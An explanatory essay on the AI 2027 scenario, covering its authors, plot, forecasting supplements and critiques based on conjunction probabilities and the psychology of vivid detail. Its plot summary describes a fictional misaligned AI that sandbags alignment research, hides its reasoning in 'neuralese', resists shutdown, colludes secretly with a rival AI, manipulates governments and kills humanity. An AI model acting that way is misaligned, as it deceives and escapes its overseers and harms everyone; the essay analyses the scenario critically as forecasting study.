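# Are detailed AI race catastrophe scenarios plausible? Conjunction, vividness and the modelling behind AI 2027

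## What AI 2027 says and what its authors claimed for it

In forecasting, a scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future might go. Some of the best-known warnings about advanced AI are scenarios with similar plots, in which rival developers race to build more capable systems, one system turns out to be misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend), and people lose control of it. The most debated example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published as a website on 3 April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in the middle of 2030. Arguments about *AI 2027* are mostly about which events it includes, their order and dates, and the odds its authors gave.

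### Authors and readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit whose first major release was *AI 2027*, according to the project's *About Us* page. In August 2021 he wrote another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He and his co-authors say he got many things wrong in it but foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

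In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an interview podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform. Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI policy group, joined around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, worked part-time on computing power and security. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the drafts in a livelier style. "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours," his co-authors wrote, and Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

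The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. The acknowledgements, which don't imply agreement, include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who has warned of its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that human-level AI is near.

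The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland put the response at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was less happy that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, which the authors had offered money for, and that many fixated on the year in the title.

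### The story up to the fork

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* centres on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025 the first AI agents reach the public. They are expensive and fail at many tasks, though specialised coding agents already save some programmers hours or days. Late that year OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is good at many things, especially helping with AI research.

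The whole plot depends on that last skill. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier applies only to algorithms. Growth in computing power, which AI 2027 treats as the source of the other half of AI progress, continues at its ordinary pace.

In AI 2027, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and lags by about six months. Its government starts to nationalise AI research, and its intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, which would let China run the model itself.

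In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. They cannot tell whether it would want to. In February Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. From then on, fear of losing a narrow lead influences every decision OpenBrain and the White House make.

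In the scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The timeline argument depends on this milestone. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier still rises only to 4, because research also needs good judgement about what to try and computing time to try it.

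Agent-3 also reasons partly in "neuralese", streams of numbers passed inside the model instead of written English, so its makers can no longer follow its thinking by reading it. AI 2027 says that if real AIs at this stage still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

Once coding is automated, OpenBrain starts using the AIs for the rest of the research process. The multiplier reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 appears. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In July, OpenBrain announces AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and releases a cheaper model to the public. DeepCent is two months behind.

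AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's misalignment to its training. OpenBrain mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow, checkable domain it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It quietly underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

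OpenBrain finds evidence against Agent-4 but no proof. When Agent-3, acting as monitor, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get *better* at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into subtle sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes have given false alarms before.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the uproar, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to shelve Agent-4 or keep using it with China close behind.

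### Race and slowdown

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but don't fix the underlying problem. Agent-5 arrives in November 2027. By December, nine months after the superhuman coder, OpenBrain has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The authors write that December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

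The takeover then takes more than two years. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials during 2028, and the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to begin an arms build-up that the AIs direct. By the end of that year, the new industrial zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the United States and China make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. But the two misaligned AIs have secretly made a deal with each other, and Consensus-1 serves them both. By mid-2030 it no longer needs people. It releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

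The slowdown ending begins at the same meeting. OpenBrain gives up some speed and changes how it builds its systems. In *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, this change starts with Safer-1, an AI researcher that is still misaligned but reasons in English its overseers can read. The company has a lead of only a few months and cannot be sure that the repair has worked, though in the story it has. A deal with China follows here too, but this time the American AI is aligned and only the Chinese one is not. Humans stay in control, though AXRP's guest conceded that very few people might hold power.

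The authors wrote the race ending first, as the outcome that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in charge from the same starting point. They recommend neither branch as a plan. Lifland said the team also tried for a while to write an ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic. This is weak evidence about the world because it reflects what five writers managed to imagine, but it shows how much luck they thought the good ending needed.

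### The five supplements

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents five papers as support for claims that the main text of AI 2027 could not fully justify.

| Supplement | Part of the story it supports |
|---|---|
| Compute forecast | Models trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants at work inside OpenBrain by 2027 |
| Timelines forecast | The superhuman coder in 2027 |
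| Takeoff forecast | The climb from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year |
| AI goals forecast | Agent-4 and its successors pursuing goals their developers did not intend |
| Security forecast | The theft of the model weights and the leaking of algorithmic secrets |

(The supplements page dates superintelligence to 2028, while the scenario's own table of milestones has December 2027.)

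Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed the supplements. He thinks the supplements make the scenario a research-backed contribution rather than just a "cool story".

The supplements played different roles in the scenario, however. By Lifland's account, the team used the computing figures directly in the story and chose Agent-4's goals from a list of hypotheses that became the goals supplement. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. The draft already included the year 2027, which the timelines model is now used to defend, and moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. So although the takeoff work helped to space the milestones, these two papers mainly explained the team's reasoning.

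The scenario's timeline came from Kokotajlo. When the writing began in 2024, he thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks that require noticing mistakes and changing course, and that perhaps a few more orders of magnitude of training aimed at that weakness would be enough to fix it. Lifland expected AGI much later at the time, in the mid-2030s.

### What the authors expected, and when

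The timelines forecast replaced some of this intuition with a measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had published a measure of progress called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR times or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve to the AI's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

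The AI Futures Project cited METR's finding that the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The group wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, AIs could by March 2027 complete software tasks that would take a skilled human years, with 80% reliability. In the scenario, that is enough for a superhuman coder, though the group expressed "high uncertainty" about what horizon a superhuman coder needs. The model behind the supplement estimates how fast the horizon will grow and what level is required, and turns these estimates into a spread of possible dates.

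A spread of dates has more than one kind of middle. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a technology that could arrive soon but might also take decades, the two can sit years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives these odds for some invention (the numbers are made up):

| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
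|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| After 2030, never more than 8% in one year | 45% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has a higher probability. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and also think there is an 80% chance that it won't happen in 2027.

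All the forecasters behind the timelines supplement placed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. In a note added to the site in November 2025, the team said that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 until January 2025 and moved to 2028 in February, two months before the launch, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and about 2031 for AGI. The scenario's timeline was therefore roughly a year earlier than the median of Kokotajlo, its lead author, and about three years earlier than that of Lifland, who wrote much of the supplement defending the date.

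None of this was secret, but a reader of a website called AI 2027 could easily miss it. Newspapers later compared the scenario's date with the authors' newer medians as if they were the same kind of number. In the same post, the team corrects this mistake and admits that it had not reported the old medians "very prominently".

The authors said plainly that they were less confident about later events. They describe the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and think it plausible that AI progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster. They start their tabletop exercise in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The misaligned Agent-4, the vote and both endings come after that point.

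Critics have raised two separate kinds of objection to the scenario. Some object to the story, because it depends on a long chain of uncertain events and its vivid detail may make the whole chain feel likelier than it is. Even a flawless timeline model would not answer them, since knowing when a superhuman coder will arrive does not settle whether China steals the weights or how ten people vote in October. Other critics object to the timeline model, and their objection would apply equally to a one-line forecast with no plot. If they are right, the published case for 2027 weakens or fails and the superhuman coder may be years further off, but the theft, the vote and the takeover could still follow in the same order.

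## How added steps lower a story's probability, and what that leaves standing

A claim that several things will all happen, which logicians call a conjunction, can never be more probable than the least probable of those things. *AI 2027* is a very long conjunction. Critics who press this point reason roughly as follows:

1. The story comes true only if every event in it happens.
2. Each event is uncertain, even supposing that all the earlier ones have happened.
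3. The probability of the whole story is the product of these step-by-step probabilities.
4. A product of many such numbers is small unless nearly all of them are close to 1, so the story is improbable.

People could lose control of AI without any Chinese hackers or a 6–4 vote, so the claim by some critics that the catastrophe at the end is also improbable needs separate support. Even the product in line 3 is harder to estimate than it looks, because it depends on how likely each step is given the steps before it.

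### The chain rule and a worked example

Probability theory gives the product an exact form, called the chain rule. For three events it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B if A has happened. Let A be the theft of OpenBrain's weights, B be China closing to within two months of OpenBrain, and C be the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4. The last factor is then the chance that officials choose the risky option with a rival two months behind them, which may be much higher than in calmer times. The rule holds for any number of events. Both sides of this debate accept it and disagree about the numbers that go into it.

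A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. For example, if a story has eight steps, each with an 80% chance, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the others, then the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the world is fast or slow. In a fast world, AI research is easy to automate and institutions react slowly, and each step has a 95% chance. In a slow world, each step has a 65% chance. The forecaster thinks the two worlds are equally likely, so each step still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance of all eight steps happening is now the average of 0.95⁸ (about 66%) and 0.65⁸ (about 3%), or roughly 35%. That is twice the earlier figure, although no individual step has become more likely.

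When the forecaster goes through the steps in order, each step that happens is evidence for the fast world, so it raises the odds of the next one.

| Step | Chance of this step, given all the earlier ones | Chance the story has held so far | The same chance if the steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 66% | 64% |
| 3 | 85% | 57% | 51% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 41% |
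| 5 | 90% | 44% | 33% |
| 6 | 91% | 41% | 26% |
| 7 | 92% | 37% | 21% |
| 8 | 93% | 35% | 17% |

Someone who writes 80% in every row has ignored seven pieces of evidence about which world this is.

The 80% figures alone don't determine the story's probability. If all eight steps either happen together or fail together, the story has an 80% chance. If some steps tend to prevent others, its chance can be as low as zero. *AI 2027* has links of both kinds. A narrow American lead makes the vote to carry on more likely, while the leak to the *New York Times* probably makes it less likely, because the uproar gives the committee a reason to stop. A defender who argues that the steps are correlated therefore has to say which ones, and in which direction.

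### The critics' versions

*AGI: Probably Not 2027*, an essay from August 2025, makes this objection most bluntly. It argues that pretty much every important detail of the AI 2027 scenario is wrong, and objects that "each of many different things has to happen the way they expect". If any one of them happens differently, more slowly or less impressively, later events become more and more unlikely. The essay argues that if the general timeline still turns out right, that will have been mostly luck.

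This objection assumes that the steps depend on each other, and it is reasonable in the two-world example, where failure of the first step lowers the chance of the second from 80% to about 69%. One failure should therefore lower confidence in the remaining steps. But by the same reasoning a success should raise it, and a critic who accepts this dependence can't also multiply the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. The date depends on only part of the plot, since a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 without a theft or a whistleblower, so the remark about luck is not fair.

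In April 2025, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the subtler objection that everything in the scenario goes unrealistically smoothly. His essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, gives his own views rather than the institute's. Harms agrees with the scenario's grim ending. He considers the race branch the only realistic one of the two, and in his own most likely timeline people lose control mostly in 2028.

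Harms compares the AI 2027 team's step-by-step way of writing to planning a building job or a software project. People who plan this way picture each stage going normally and then finish late, an error known as the planning fallacy. Over thirty months something abnormal is very likely to happen, even though each particular upset is unlikely. His examples include tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a criminal scandal around an important chief executive and sudden regulation. A surprise such as a hardware breakthrough can also speed up AI development, but he thinks such surprises can't speed it up by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it.

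Another invented example shows how this affects a date. A project has eight stages, one after the other. Each stage has a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking nine, independently of the rest. A story that follows the most likely outcome at each stage has the project finished in 24 months. The chance of that is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, and the median completion time is 36 months. The 24-month story is still more likely than any other single story. For instance, the chance that only the third stage runs late is about 2.5%.

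In this example 36 months is also the most likely finishing time, because there are 28 ways to have exactly two delays. The most likely path therefore doesn't lead to the most likely date. The two match again if delays cluster. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where stages run late 5% of the time and one where they run late 55% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the most likely finishing time is now 24 months, at 33%, while the median stays at 36.

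Harms sees an early mode and a later median in *AI 2027* too, with the most likely story reaching loss of control at the end of 2027 and the median story around 2030 or 2031. He found a similar pattern in public AGI forecasts on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which peaked around the end of 2027 and had a median of 2031.

Harms gives examples, not data, to support the claim that surprises mostly cause delay. The direction still seems right, because a stage that usually takes three months can finish at most three months early but can run late by any amount. This doesn't establish how large the delay will be, and Harms expected events to run only slightly slower than in the scenario. He also predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event had happened, and he wished *AI 2027* had made that warning more visible than a footnote.

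### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known reply to arguments that multiply the probabilities of many steps, calling their error the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had set out "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances at the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

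*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the fallacy before disputing it. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the chance each stage has today, instead of its chance given that every earlier stage has happened. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, so the story may not need every step listed. And they avoid extreme numbers. A person who never goes above 80% will give any ten-step story at most 11%. To give a twenty-step story a 50% chance, the same person would have to put nearly 97% on a typical step, which feels reckless even when it is correct. A motivated sceptic can exploit this reluctance by listing more stages.

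Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen at death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right and had said so in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly, and gave little weight to the worry that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He put the chance of physical revival without a simulation below 0.1%, so leaving it out hardly changed his estimate. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

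He conceded that fully absorbing three imagined surprises is hard, and that people should therefore take estimates of this kind less seriously. He also acknowledged that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, a flaw he later corrected. Both admissions support Yudkowsky's point that how someone draws up the list can change the answer.

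Kaufman still thinks the method is good. It makes a forecaster think through the steps, and he says it helps against the planning fallacy, the error Harms sees in *AI 2027*. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will get through each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final number directly. He adds that two failures don't show that the method usually fails, and he asked readers for more cases. His comparison with sales is limited, because a business can measure each step on past customers, but nobody has data on how often an AI company's best model sabotages its own safety research.

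More recently, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog applied the same argument to AI catastrophe in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. He listed five ways the catastrophe might fail to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed to prevent it.

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
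|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training happens to produce aligned AI | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| People catch the AI misbehaving and shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%, which Bentham's Bulldog still considers an insane risk to run. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had conditioned each number on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all, so he thinks a doom story with several controversial steps deserves some scepticism.

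Harms answered that a forecaster can say he is conditioning on earlier steps and still not do it well enough. He objected in particular to Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to an "outside view" on each step, a general sense of how uncertain such things are. By the fourth row of the table, ordinary training has failed and so has every better method researchers came up with. People in that world evidently understand their AIs less well than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he may need to be less optimistic that they would catch the problem in time. If each of the three middle safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the total rises from 2.6% to 9%.

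To show how vague numbers can mislead, Harms applied the method to survival. For humanity to survive superintelligence over the next hundred years, it has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving that year reasonable. If every year gets the same figure, the chance that AI kills everyone within the century comes to 63%. Careless multiplication can make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely, depending on which one someone has divided into steps.

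Harms also named routes to disaster outside the five rows. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog himself put the chance of that at 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment. One rogue AI among many aligned ones could hold everyone hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. People might also gradually hand over control because those who refused could no longer compete. There may also be routes nobody has thought of.

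None of this makes the plot of *AI 2027* likely. Correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy may double or triple a small probability without making it large. Even if each of thirty steps has a generous 95% chance, given all the earlier ones, the chance of all thirty is 21%. Some steps, such as the automation of AI research and the committee's vote, are also largely unrelated.

### Rival stories are improbable too

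Suppose a critic offers a different future in equal detail. Spies fail to steal the weights, a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips in August 2027, Congress passes a licensing law the following spring, and a company in London automates AI research in 2031. This story is also a long conjunction, so its probability is tiny. Harms noticed the same problem with his own complaint about smoothness. Adding a few strange events would make *AI 2027* more realistic in general character, but those particular events probably wouldn't happen, so the story as written would become less likely.

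In the example with eight independent steps, the full story has a 17% chance. A rival that differs from it at exactly one step has a chance of about 4%, and most of the others are less likely. But there are 255 rivals in total, and together they account for the remaining 83%. So a critic can be quite sure that the story is wrong somewhere without having a better story to replace it.

Comparing a detailed story with a vague one can mislead. "AI progress slows down for some reason" covers so many possible stories that it would be far more probable than *AI 2027* even if fast progress were likely. It is fairer to compare it with a similarly broad claim, such as "some company automates AI research within a few years and loses control of the result". Counting the plot points of *AI 2027* doesn't help to decide which of these two broad claims is more probable.

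The authors' summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario their "best guess" at what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, stressed the "a" in the authors' phrase "a scenario" and granted that the story was conceivable. Both descriptions can be right, because the best guess among thousands of possible stories may have a chance of 1% or less and still be more likely than any other.

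### The path, the outcome and the date

A critic who calls *AI 2027* improbable might mean its exact path, with these events in this order. Or the critic might mean its main outcome, that people lose control to a misaligned AI by any route and at any time. The critic might also mean the date, which in the scenario is the end of 2027. The relation between path and outcome is simple:

P(outcome) = P(outcome by this path) + P(outcome by all other paths)

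When a writer adds a detail that the outcome doesn't need, some probability moves from the first term to the second, and the total stays the same. Suppose only three of the eight independent steps in the invented story matter to its outcome. Those three have a 51% chance of all happening. The other five steps lower the story's probability to 17%, but the outcome's probability is still at least 51%, and higher if there are routes that avoid those three steps.

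The events of *AI 2027* also differ in how much depends on them.

| Event in the scenario | Does losing control require it? | Does losing control by the end of 2027 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese theft of Agent-2's weights | No | No |
| A superhuman coder in March 2027 | No, a later one would do | Yes, or something close to it |
| AIs that reason in neuralese | No, though it makes misalignment harder to notice | Possibly, since it also makes the AIs more capable |
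| A misaligned AI that people cannot overpower | Yes | Yes |
| A 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 | No, any failure to stop would do | No, for the same reason |
| Biological weapons in 2030 | No | No |

The conjunction argument applies fully to the exact path, because every step in it has to happen. It applies to the date only through the steps that have to be finished in time, which Harms's delays make less likely. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least as fast. Someone can accept that figure and still give the exact plot, with its theft in February and its leak in October, almost no chance.

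To lower the probability of the outcome, a critic has to find something that every route to it requires. Loss of control to a misaligned AI can't be more likely than the existence of a misaligned AI powerful enough to take control, so someone who gives such an AI a 10% chance of existing can't give loss of control more than 10%. Bentham's Bulldog attempted this kind of argument. His five rows are barriers that he thinks a catastrophe from misalignment would have to get past, rather than events in a particular story, so Harms had to dispute the numbers or find ways round the barriers. Showing that China probably won't steal the weights in February 2027 does much less to lower the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe doesn't require that theft.

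Someone can doubt specific events in a scenario and still expect its outcome. In his MIRI essay, Harms doubts that particular theft, expects several American companies to stay within two months of the leader, and disagrees with other parts of the plot. He still expects people to lose control, roughly a year later than in the scenario.

Defenders can also misuse the distinction. The existence of other routes doesn't establish how likely they are, and many of them may depend on the same doubtful steps. The conjunction argument also matters to readers who came to expect catastrophe only because each step in the story seemed reasonable. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether added detail misleads people in this way. If the path is improbable, these readers have lost their original reason for expecting catastrophe, but they haven't gained a reason to expect the opposite. They need evidence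 about the steps that all the routes share.

A low probability for one path also doesn't settle whether governments should prepare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that defence planners work out responses to contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. They plan for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they consider it unlikely, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. A plan can be useful even if events don't follow the written scenario, as long as they share the features the plan is built around. A plan based on *AI 2027* is therefore safer if it relies on the possibility of a misaligned AI that people can't easily stop than if it relies on the theft or the vote.

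## Whether vivid detail makes readers overestimate likelihood

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* convinces people more through narrative technique than through forecasting. It reminded him of "the old Linda is a bank teller scenario", a puzzle from research on judgement, and he remarked that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but aren't good at estimating probabilities from them. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot the techniques, one of which is to change the subject to politics. At the point where a reader might ask how OpenBrain built Agent-3, the story moves to the president's briefing about it.

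Marcus made the Linda remark in passing and gave no data on readers, but it implies that people who read the detailed story assign catastrophe a higher probability than the story's evidence justifies. Psychologists have tested similar claims on other stories since the 1970s. Any effect on readers of *AI 2027* is inferred from those experiments, so the inference depends on what they measured.

### Linda, Poland and the professional forecasters

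Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a short sketch of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students ranked the second statement higher, even though it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

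| Group | Number of people | Share who ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course | 53 | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |

This mistake, judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller and report that resemblance as a probability, a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. When another group of students ranked the same statements by resemblance, their order was almost identical. And when the researchers left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone got the answer right. So the extra detail misled people because it fitted the impression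 they already had of her.

The researchers then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to see the error. When 142 students had only the two statements to compare, 85% still chose the feminist bank teller as more likely. Another 58 students read the correct argument alongside the tempting but wrong one, and 65% found the wrong one more convincing. Statistical training did help when the comparison was this plain. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

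The Linda problem relies on a description of her personality, whereas *AI 2027* is mostly a chain of causes. Tversky and Kahneman found that a plausible cause can mislead people too. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% of a new group chose the combination.

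Their experiment most similar to *AI 2027* took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few large answers, were 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second. Adding the invasion cannot raise the probability, yet it more than tripled the estimate. In a similar test, 245 students put the probability of a flood drowning over a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the probability of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

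Tversky and Kahneman suggest how this happens. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the answer is fairly high. They then start from that probability and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance that there is no invasion. A story written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, as the AI 2027 team wrote theirs, makes the same mistake easy to make at every step.

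Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman think this makes the test more realistic, because people in ordinary life seldom get the long and short versions side by side. Readers of *AI 2027* are in the same position unless they stop to ask how likely the bare outcome is. But the increase in Istanbul was only a third of a percentage point, and both groups still thought a break very unlikely, so the result is weak evidence that a story can raise someone's estimate from 1% to 50%. The researchers also designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are.

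Detail can also make a story seem less likely. Students who read that Bill was unimaginative and lifeless weren't misled by "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", because the two parts clash. Marcus seems to have reacted this way to *AI 2027*. The more he read, the less plausible he found each passage.

### Imagining an outcome and spelling it out

The Istanbul forecasters judged an outcome together with a cause. For AI policy, it matters more whether a story makes people think the outcome itself, losing control of AI, is more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested something closer to this. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The exercise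 gave neither group better evidence about the election, so it couldn't justify the difference between them.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to one of the major end-of-season games. However, the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record, which is odd because teams earn those invitations largely by winning. The effect appears less reliable than the election result alone suggests.

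Carroll also asked some participants to explain how the imagined event could come about, but this had no effect beyond that of imagining it. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because it comes to mind easily. If that applies to *AI 2027*, a reader who skipped all five supplements could be as affected as one who studied them.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Listing specific cases in this way is called unpacking. Unpacking a possibility raises its judged probability,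 and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people might simply be taking the mention of cancer as a hint that cancer matters. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone digit gives no such hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. This usually happens when people judge several possibilities separately, but when they weigh only one possibility against its opposite, the two estimates add up to 100%.

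*AI 2027* unpacks the loss of control by describing one route to it in great detail. Bentham's Bulldog's table of five barriers unpacks the alternative by listing ways for the catastrophe not to happen. According to support theory, the scenario should raise a reader's estimate and the table should lower it, even if neither tells the reader anything new. The slowdown ending may partly offset the effect of the race ending, but both endings share the same fast start, so neither leads the reader to picture a world in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2040.

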